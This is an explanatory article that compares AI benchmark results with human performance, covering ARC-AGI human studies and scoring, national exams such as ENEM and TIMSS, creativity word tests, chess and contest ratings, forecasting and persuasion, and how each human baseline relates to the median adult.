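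For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle, ARC Prize ran its own human study between November 2024 and May 2025. The 407 participants worked alone at computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They came from many professions. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between performance and anything participants reported about themselves, including experience with programming and mathematics. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

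ARC Prize then kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved within their first two attempts. (About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid, and solving one of the grids was enough.) This filter is the basis for the claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. Roughly nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, so a puzzle that seven or eight of them failed still counts as solvable by humans. According to the forum post, no individual is known to have scored 100% on the hidden puzzles that ARC Prize uses to test models.

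The average participant did much worse than 100%, though the published averages disagree:

| What the human figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved, at least in part | 100% |
| Average success rate per puzzle, after selection | 75% |
| Attempts at test grids that succeeded, after selection | 66% |
| Attempts that succeeded, all candidate puzzles | 62% |
| Average human performance on ARC Prize's website | 60% |
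| Estimated average on the hidden test puzzles | 53% or less |

The first four figures come from Chollet and colleagues, and the last two come from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which derives the 53% from a chart of how many people solved each puzzle. The 53% is the most relevant average because models are tested on the hidden puzzles. The easy puzzles that ARC Prize put in its public training set probably raised the 75% a lot.

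The study's pay rewarded people for skipping hard puzzles, and any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so some of the failures come from people who hardly tried, which lowers the averages. The selection rule raises the averages because it favors puzzles on which the testers happened to do well. A puzzle that only one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of ten testers, which would give it a recorded success rate of at least 20%. More than 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers, so borderline cases were probably common.

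In May 2025, every model that Chollet and colleagues list scored 3% or less on ARC-AGI-2, below every human figure in the table. GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9%, level with the lowest human average but below the others. Gemini Deep Think, at 85%, and Opus 5, at 90.4% in July 2026, beat all the averages. The only human figure still above the models' scores is the 100%, which no person achieved. None of the human figures is a median, but 90.4% is so far above the averages that the median participant is very unlikely to have matched it.

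### ARC-AGI-3

The small games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions. ARC Prize tested people on them several days a week at a center in San Francisco, paying $115 to $140 for 90 minutes plus $5 for each game completed. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants had one attempt per game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. ARC Prize excluded a few sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

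"Humans solve 100%" again means that each game has at least two solvers. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people played and finished each of the 25 public games, for a total of 342 plays and 145 complete solutions (42%). On 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player failed. The private games, on which ARC Prize scores models, are harder. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the commentator Alberto writes that humans "reliably score >90%", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

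The benchmark's 100% has another meaning as well, because a model's score is not the share of games it wins. For each level the scorers divide the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and square the result:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score for a level can't exceed about 132% (1.15 squared), and later levels count for more. The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize later changed it to the median of the players who completed the level, because one lucky run could set too strict a standard. The change raised scores by only about half a point.

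A forum commenter, momom2, correctly objects that this guarantees a high human score, because people define the 100% and those who never finish don't affect the baseline. As a result, a model that finished every level with twice the baseline's actions would score 25% and look far below human level, even though it would have finished more games than the typical participant.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
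|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The earlier models' low scores did reflect failure to finish games. According to The Decoder, all models combined had solved six of the 25 public games (24%) when Opus 5 set its record, while people finished 42% of their plays of those games. So in July 2026, models in the standard setup were still behind the average tested person.

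The two score columns differ in whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning. With the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after each action and scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize older material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, and Sol completed all six. The tripling in that title must refer to a different pair of scores, because the rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as long as testers report them clearly.

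Memory mattered even more for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features and reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score in the standard setup. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the setup with memory is arguably closer to the conditions of the human study. The standard setup is still fairer for comparing models from different companies.

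ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with memory, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline excludes players who gave up, so Astra is further above the median participant than the comparison suggests. In six months, models went from scoring below the human score on this benchmark, however it is defined, to scoring above it under nearly every definition.

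Models may have practiced for these tests, which complicates the comparison. The human participants had never seen the games, while Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder describes a private benchmark of similar puzzle games on which Opus 5 gained far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. On the older puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number codes for colors during a test without being told them, which *ARC-AGI-3* takes as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. If models have practiced, the closest human comparison is someone who has also practiced, and first-time players' scores don't show how well that person would do.

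### A percentile for each faculty

The Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a protocol that would replace most of these figures with percentiles. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

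Researchers first give an AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format and include some that are easy for people and some at the limit of human ability. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outscores on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

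Using percentiles avoids pooling, because a percentile compares the system with one person at a time. Reporting one for each ability also shows weaknesses that an overall average would hide, as when a system is at the 99th percentile in reasoning but the 20th in learning. The education requirement makes the sample's median somewhat higher than that of all adults, so a system slightly below the sample's median could still be above the median adult.

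The protocol is expensive because each person must do enough of a faculty's tasks to get a score on it, whereas ARC Prize could give each participant a small share of the puzzles. Burnell and colleagues suggest IRT as one way to calculate the scores, which would help when people take different tasks. The sample must also be fairly large. If a system outscores exactly half of a sample of 100 people, its percentile has a margin of error of about ten points either way. With 1,000 people, the margin is about three points. Poorly designed tasks and variation between the system's runs add to this sampling error.

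When the paper appeared in March 2026, its example profiles used hypothetical systems and illustrative human scores. Much of the list lacked good tests, particularly metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues said they were working with academic researchers to build the missing tests.

Until percentiles of this kind are common, readers depend on developers to say whom they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, addresses model reports that claim performance above the human average without defining the level of expertise of the people averaged. Under the standard, developers should report the size of the human sample, how they recruited it, how the human test differed from the AI test, and how they got people to perform well. For the ARC-AGI studies, this would include the $5 per solved puzzle, the time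 limits, and the memory that models lacked in some setups. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet it with nine well-described volunteers. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

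## Tests on which the spread of human scores is known

Human baselines for AI benchmarks often come from a few dozen people who don't represent any wider population. National exams and school surveys test thousands of people and record who they are and how widely their scores vary. A model's score on the same questions can therefore be converted to a percentile, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

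*Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, by Taschetto and Fileto, reports the scores of 665,421 candidates on the ENEM, Brazil's university admission exam. The average was 39.8%, and a quarter of the candidates scored above 47.8%. A model that got half the questions right would outscore more than three-quarters of these candidates, even though 50% is a failing grade on many school tests.

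Anyone who has all the candidates' scores can find a percentile by counting. With only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, an analyst can estimate the percentile of a score x as

percentile = 100 × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, which is 50% at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2. Human scores rarely follow that distribution exactly, so percentiles calculated this way are approximate.

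### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Eric Martínez disputed that rank in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The 90th percentile roughly fits the people who took the exam in Illinois in February, but many of them had failed it the previous July. GPT-4's rank falls as the comparison group gets stronger, although its answers stay the same:

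| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4 therefore scored close to the median newly qualified lawyer on the whole exam but far below that median on the essays. None of these percentiles measures its rank among all adults.

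### Eighth-grade mathematics in 56 places

TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science in schools, tests random samples of pupils, so its results describe whole national school populations. In 2011, 56 countries and regions took part, typically with about 150 schools and 4,000 pupils each. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) gave 88 of the eighth-grade mathematics questions to GPT-4V, Gemini-Pro-Vision and two versions of Qwen-VL, all now outdated. The 2024 preprint by Nguyen and colleagues covered only GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision.

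Each model answered the questions under 11 slightly different sets of instructions. The researchers marked the answers by hand with the official TIMSS rubric and used the survey's own difficulty, discrimination and guessing values to estimate each model's ability θ. For ten questions that allow partial credit, they used an extended IRT formula. They combined each model's 11 estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

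GPT-4V had the highest estimated score, ahead of every national average. Its lead over second-placed South Korea was statistically significant by percentage correct (p < 0.01) but not with IRT (p = 0.24), because the margins of error on the national averages were wider with IRT. Some ranks also changed, and Hungary dropped five places, although Fang and colleagues expected the two methods to agree fairly well because TIMSS questions are already of high quality.

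Fang and colleagues conclude from IRT that GPT-4V's performance is not superhuman, since it shares its rank with South Korea, Singapore and Chinese Taipei. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scores are equal. National averages are also a poor standard for "superhuman", because a model that matches one still scores below roughly half the pupils in that country.

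The national averages are more useful for comparing a model with the median human. Suppose a country's average is one standard deviation above the international average, and scores are equally spread out in both groups. A model that matched that country's average would be near the 50th percentile there and the 84th internationally. GPT-4V scored at least as high as the averages of the strongest countries, so it was probably above the median eighth-grader in most of the 56 places. TIMSS doesn't test adults, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4V compares with the median adult.

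Few tests allow this kind of comparison, because the researcher needs a defined population, the questions, and either the human answers or the published item values. Fang and colleagues point out that test companies keep questions such as those in the SAT private for commercial reasons, while the organizers of the PISA school survey keep theirs private to measure change over time. The only academic tests Fang and colleagues know of that researchers can use without a formal agreement are certain years of TIMSS and its sister reading survey, PIRLS.

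Published questions may also be in a model's training data. Fang and colleagues consider this unlikely for their questions, partly because the models could not identify them from their official ID numbers. That is weak evidence, since a model can learn a question and its answer without learning its ID number.

### Brazil's university entrance exam

Taschetto and Fileto ran ten AI models on the ENEM exams of 2022 and 2023. Each exam has 45 multiple-choice questions in each of four subject areas, but the examiners annulled one mathematics question each year. The researchers replaced pictures with official text descriptions so that they could include text-only models. They first scored the AI models with the examiners' values for difficulty, discrimination and guessing. They then used the human candidates' answers to fit a second scoring model with a separate ability for each subject area.

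| Model | Trained for reasoning | Overall score | Mathematics score | Mathematics θ | Approximate percentile in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 94% | 84% | 2.68 | Above 99th |
| o1 | Yes | 92% | 80% | 2.34 | 99th |
| o3-mini | Yes | 91% | 84% | 2.37 | 99th |
| o4-mini | Yes | 84% | 73% | 2.02 | 98th |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 75% | 68% | 1.69 | 95th |
| GPT-4o | No | 75% | 30% | −0.42 | 34th |
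| DeepSeek V3 | No | 72% | 36% | 0.41 | 66th |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 63% | 20% | −0.86 | 19th |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 58% | 32% | −0.62 | 27th |
| Llama 4 Scout | No | 53% | 27% | | |

The percentiles come from applying Φ to θ, which assumes that candidates' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Taschetto and Fileto report a mathematics θ of 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout, which is probably an error because models with higher mathematics scores have negative θ values.

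The weakest model scores 53% overall, above the 47.8% that marks the top quarter of candidates. In mathematics, however, four of the ten models score below the candidates' average of 34%. Taschetto and Fileto list only GPT-4o mini and the two Llama models as below average, but their table shows that GPT-4o is as well. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 have almost the same overall score, yet in mathematics GPT-4o is near the 34th percentile and DeepSeek R1 is near the 95th.

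The percentage of correct answers can mislead even on the single overall scale. R1 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-4o, but its θ is 1.27, about the 90th percentile, while GPT-4o's is 1.73, about the 96th. The difference depends on which questions they got right. A correct answer to a hard question earns less credit when the test-taker has missed easier ones, because a lucky guess is then more likely.

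With 44 or 45 mathematics questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so Maverick's 32% can't be distinguished from the human average. GPT-4o scored 75% on the exams here, but Taschetto and Fileto cite earlier work in which comparable models scored about 88%, so the testing setup may have lowered its score. The models' scores may also be too high, because the exams were public before the models came out and some of the questions may have been in their training data.

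All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would do. The median candidate is also probably stronger on such an exam than the median Brazilian adult, because people who apply to university have usually finished secondary school or are about to.

### The survey closest to all adults

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC, tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving in random samples of people aged 16 to 65. These samples represent the adult population more closely than the people tested in any school survey or entrance exam. The OECD keeps most of the questions confidential so that it can reuse them.

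For *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the OECD asked computer scientists to judge which PIAAC questions AI could answer. They judged that it could answer about 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions. These are opinions about the AI of 2021, and they give no percentile. If the OECD gave the questions to a current model and scored the answers with its own item values, it would come close to directly testing the claim about the median human in those skills.

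### Ten unrelated words

Exams reward correct answers, so they say little about tasks without one. Psychologists measure one part of creativity with the Divergent Association Task, in which a person lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from the words that tend to appear near it in text. The score is

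score = 100 × average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words

Cosine similarity is near 1 for closely related words and near 0 for unrelated ones. Most people score between 50 and 100. People who score higher also tend to do better on other creativity tests.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with people. It used 100,000 volunteers from five English-speaking countries, half men and half women, split equally among five age groups. They had found the test through news articles, social media or word of mouth, so they weren't a random sample of adults. Each model took the test 500 times. The main comparison included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 and GeminiPro, all now old.

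GPT-4's average was above the human mean, GeminiPro's was about equal to it, and GPT-4-turbo did worse than GPT-4. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At the highest temperature they tried, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the human mean, but none matched the mean of the top-scoring half of people.

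That last result is better for models than it seems, because the mean of the upper half of a normal distribution is at about the 79th percentile. A model can score below that mean and still beat three-quarters of people. The comparison is also slightly unfair to models, because it compares a model's average over 500 attempts with the scores of people selected for doing well on one attempt, some of whom were lucky.

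GPT-4's percentile depends heavily on the human sample. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* reports a human mean of 76.95. Against that sample, a score of 85.6 would be near the 92nd percentile. In *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023), GPT-4 beat 96% of people when it always chose the most probable next word. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) describes the wider literature on such tests as contradictory, probably because the methods differ.

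HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports a Hong Kong study in which about 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses both averaged about 79. The Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, a co-author's institute, says in a Chinese-language notice, *人类与大语言模型发散性创造力的大规模比较研究* (2025), that the study covered nine models and that the human mean was slightly higher. The preprint, Wang, Huang and colleagues' *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* (2024), dates from September 2024, so the models in that version are at least two years old.

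Researchers have since run newer models. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 of them, including ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4-pro and Kimi 2.6. Their human mean, from 26,585 people, is 80.86, with a standard deviation of 6.58. Their statistical analysis has a separate term for each family of models, which makes it possible to work out each family's approximate average:

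| Model family | Versions tested | Approximate average score | Approximate human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 2.6 | 83 | 65th |
| Mistral | Four sizes | 82 | 57th |
| Llama | Two sizes | 81 | 52nd |
| ERNIE | 4.5-turbo and 5 | 81 | 50th |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 38th |
| GLM | 4.7-flash, 4.7 and 5.1 | 78 | 32nd |
| ChatGPT | Five, from 3.5-turbo to 5.4 | 77 | 27th |
| DeepSeek | V4-flash and V4-pro | 75 | 20th |

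The table omits Qwen and Pythia, which include many very small models. The figures are based on the assumption that each version in a family gave about the same number of valid responses. They are also family averages, so a strong model may do better than its row suggests.

On this task, newer models show no clear gain over GPT-4, although they are far stronger on most other tests. The best family average is only slightly above the human mean, and several well-known families are below it. The claim about the median human holds here only for the best models.

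Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Their fitted curve peaks at about 96 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and then falls. The fall may not be real, because a curve of that shape has to turn down somewhere and the sizes of the closed models are only estimates.

The task may also measure something different in models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) question its validity because it mainly captures novelty, while creativity also requires that an idea fit its purpose. They compare models with two programs that aren't creative but can still score well: one picks random dictionary words, and the other is designed to score high.

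The models scored lower than people on creative writing. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared movie synopses and haikus by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Vicuna, with human-written ones, using a similar measure of distance between words. The human writers were probably more skilled than the general public, though, so this comparison doesn't show where the models stand against the median person.

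### Whether imitation stops at the human average

Haipeng Shen, one of the researchers in the Hong Kong study, thinks the equal averages make sense because models learn from human data. "On average, they should score the same as us," he told HKU Bulletin.

The argument starts from the fact that developers first train a language model to predict the next word in human text. The model does best at this when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60% of writers would answer a question correctly, a perfect predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. A model that picks answers according to those probabilities gets the same score, on average, as the people it imitates. More text or a larger model would bring its score closer to their average but not above it.

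Even if this is right, the average is that of the people who wrote the text, who are not typical adults. Most people who write about chemistry, for example, know some chemistry. GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, scored higher on MMLU in 2020 than the crowd workers did. Imitation alone can therefore put a model well above the median adult on specialist subjects.

The Hong Kong results don't fit simple imitation either, because a model that copied the human distribution would match its spread as well as its mean. The models' average was similar to people's, but people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, and models' scores only from 70 to 85. A random sample of 1,000 words from people's answers contained 577 different words, while a sample of the same size from models' answers contained 181. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that 70% of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope",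 while the most common human word, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of people's lists.

One reply to the argument is that averaging cancels individual errors. Suppose that on each question of a test, 40% of people choose the right answer and 20% choose each of three wrong answers. The average person scores 40%, and so does a model that picks answers with the same probabilities. A model that always gives the most probable answer scores 100%. This works only when people's errors differ, because if half of them share the same misconception, the most probable answer is wrong every time.

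Numerical estimates work the same way. If each person's guess has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 guesses has a typical error of about 2. But if everyone also tends to guess 5 too high, averaging doesn't remove that shared error.

The other reply is that developers no longer train models by imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones, which makes similar answers more likely in the future. If the reward depends on correctness, a rare correct answer gets reinforced and a common wrong one does not. A standard formula describes the ideal result of this training when the developer also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior:

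new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is one-third, the odds of a correct answer rise about twentyfold. A model that was right 30% of the time is then right 90% of the time, well above the human average it started from. A model that was right 0.1% of the time reaches only 2%, so imitation still matters as a starting point.

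The ENEM results are consistent with this reply. DeepSeek R1 and V3 are the same size, but R1 had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning. R1 got 68% of the mathematics questions right, compared with 36% for V3. All five reasoning models beat all five others in mathematics. But R1 did worse than V3 in natural sciences and languages, so the benefit wasn't general. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer reasoning R1 does before it answers.

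Developers use reinforcement learning to reward agreeableness to human raters as well as correctness, and Zhuo and colleagues suggest this may be one reason for the shrinking gains on the word task. Nakajima and colleagues likewise hypothesize that this kind of training makes responses more appropriate but less creative. On their revised task, which also scores appropriateness, smaller model families often ranked as the most creative.

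Neither group tested that explanation directly. A model could score far above the human average on the word task, since a program computes the score and a developer could use it as the reward in training. A model trained that way would probably outscore nearly everyone, but that wouldn't show it had become better at inventing things.

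## Models against competitors and professionals

Contestants and paid professionals have strong reasons to do their best, which volunteers in a research study sometimes lack. The results of contestants and professionals show what skilled people can do, but they are a poor guide to the median adult, who has never entered a programming contest or designed a ring for a client. A model that loses to these skilled people may still be far better than the median adult at the same task.

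### Elo ratings and the median entrant

Chess organizations rank players with Elo ratings, which predict how any two players will do against each other. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 0.91. After each game the organization updates the rating:

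new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how quickly ratings change. If K is 20, a player rated 1500 gains about 15 points by beating someone rated 1700 and drops about 5 by losing to them.

The first formula is the IRT formula with c = 0 and the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. As in IRT, only differences matter, so a rating is meaningful only within the group of players who compete with each other.

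AI Impacts, a research group that studies progress in AI, collected typical chess ratings for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). They happen to be almost evenly spaced:

| Player | Elo rating | Expected score against the player one row up |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | |
| Average player | 1500 | 98% |
| Professional | 2200 | 98% |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person | 2882 | 98% |
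| Best chess program in July 2020 | 3558 | 98% |

By this measure the best program was about as far above Carlsen as the average player is above a beginner. The comparison is rough because the program's rating comes from a separate list for computers.

The average player in the table is average among people who play chess, so the median adult is probably closer to the beginner. Contests with qualifying rounds are far more selective. If only the best 1% of a population qualified, the median entrant would be better than 99.5% of that population. Real qualifying rounds don't select the best people so exactly, but entrants also train for the event, which most people never do.

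OpenAI's 2024 entry in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, finished in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That is almost exactly the median contestant. But the 2026 contest had nearly 400 participants from more than 90 countries, or about four per country, according to 24 часа's *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (2026). An average result in that field is probably out of reach for more than 99% of adults.

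### Whether machines stopped inside the human range

If AI tended to stop near human level, older kinds of AI should have stopped there too. In chess they didn't, though they took about 49 years to get from beginner level to superhuman level. AI Impacts starts the count in 1957, when a program played at about 800. It ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and the highest rating any person had reached was Garry Kasparov's 2851. (IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.)

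Over those 49 years the best programs gained about 43 points a year. From 2006 to 2020 they gained about 47 a year, so progress didn't slow after they passed the best players. The 43-point rate is uncertain because the 1957 rating comes from a chart with no sources. At that rate, programs would have spent about three decades above the average player and below the world champion. An observer in the middle of that period could easily have concluded that computers had stopped improving somewhere above the median player.

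Go programs took at least 30 years to advance from beating human beginners to beating the top-ranked player. They played better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 360 Elo points.

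AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled pictures, and the usual test allows five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. The best program was right on 71.8% of pictures in 2010, AlexNet on 84.7% in 2012, and a Microsoft system on 95.5% in 2015.

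The human levels here come from very few people. The untrained level, 81%, is the median of five people whose scores ranged from 74% to 89%, so AlexNet beat the median but not the best of them. The trained level, 94.9%, is the score of the better of two people who had studied the categories. Its margin of error is about one point, which is larger than the Microsoft system's lead over that person.

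The crossing time also depends on where the levels are set. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, counts a program as a beginner when its error rate is twice the human rate and as superhuman when it is half. It gives a crossing time of four years for ImageNet, from 2013 to 2017, and 18 years for one form of poker, from a program that played better than average in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. The 1997 start is uncertain because developers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and seldom recorded how ordinary players did.

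These histories can't show how often machines stall, because AI Impacts chose skills in which machines had already surpassed people. But they do show that it is normal for machines to take a long time to get from the level of the average person to that of the best, and that slow progress in this range need not prevent them from surpassing the best.

### Programming and mathematics contests

General-purpose language models have gone through the same range in programming contests within about two years. OpenAI's IOI result rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025, when only five of the 330 human participants did better. AI systems have since matched or beaten the best human entrants in several contests:

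| Contest | Human field | Best human result | AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals 2025 (university programming) | 139 teams | 11 of 12 problems | OpenAI 12, Google 10 |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm division | 12 finalists | 4,300 points | OpenAI 8,300 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 666 students | Full marks (7 students) | Full marks, according to Huawei and Xiaohongshu |
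| IOI 2026 | Nearly 400 students | 498.27 of 600 points | Nvidia 535.4 |

The ICPC finalists came from about 3,000 participating universities, 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. Even if each university had sent only one team of ordinary students, the median finalist would have been better than about 98% of them.

The AtCoder finals are harder still, since the organizers invite only 12 people to each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants look for exact solutions to mathematical problems. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in a seven-hour contest, including two that no finalist solved. It needed almost six hours and five wrong attempts before it solved the last one. In the heuristic division, contestants look for the best approximate solution to one open-ended problem. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's system there in 2025. According to Understanding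 AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organizers chose a problem for 2026 that was designed to favor human contestants, and OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

A single win can overstate a system's ability. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese startup Sakana AI finished ahead of 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest. But it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and its rating over several contests was equal to 66th place among active users, according to CNews's *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026). Even 66th place is far above the site's median user.

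Contest results also depend on what developers build around the model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a small Nvidia model that initially scored 130 points on the IOI 2025 problems. Training on selected contest problems raised its score to 291. Repeatedly generating, testing and revising solutions then raised it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, without further training. The larger system that Nvidia entered in 2026 had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. Those rules don't equalize computing power, and Nvidia specialized the system for this contest, so its score is weaker evidence about general-purpose models than OpenAI's results are.

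The mathematics result rests partly on company statements. Huawei and Xiaohongshu submitted their systems' solutions to the olympiad's organizers for grading and then announced full marks themselves, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Deedy Das, an investor, said four other leading models also got full marks when he gave them the problems. In 2025, the best models scored below the five students who got full marks.

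Models' scores on contests like these will now plateau at or above those of the best human entrants, far above what the median adult would score.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting questions have clear answers too, but nobody knows them when the forecasters reply. ForecastBench, a benchmark of such questions, reports a public median and a median for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Both medians use the group's median forecast on each question, which is a much stricter standard than the median member's score.

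Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast three events, all of which occur. Each person gives 20% to a different event and 80% to the other two, so each has a Brier score of 0.24. The median forecast is 80% for all three events, which gives a score of 0.04. A model with a score of 0.10 would beat all three people but lose to the median forecast, or "public median".

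In 2026, models appeared to forecast about as well as the average participant on forecasting sites, but still worse than superforecasters. This makes forecasting one of the few contests in which models are near the middle of the human competitors. The average participant is probably better than the median adult, because people choose to enter tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup and tend to follow the news closely.

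Persuasion has no correct answers, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds or give money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. This ratio doesn't give a percentile, but if canvassers are better at raising money than people who have never done it, the systems are well above the median adult at this task.

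### Two tests of paid work

A contest problem comes with a complete statement and a scoring rule, but paid work usually ends in a document, drawing or video that someone has to judge. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval consists of 1,320 tasks of this kind, 30 for each of 44 occupations. OpenAI picked occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote the tasks, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment buyer or a report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

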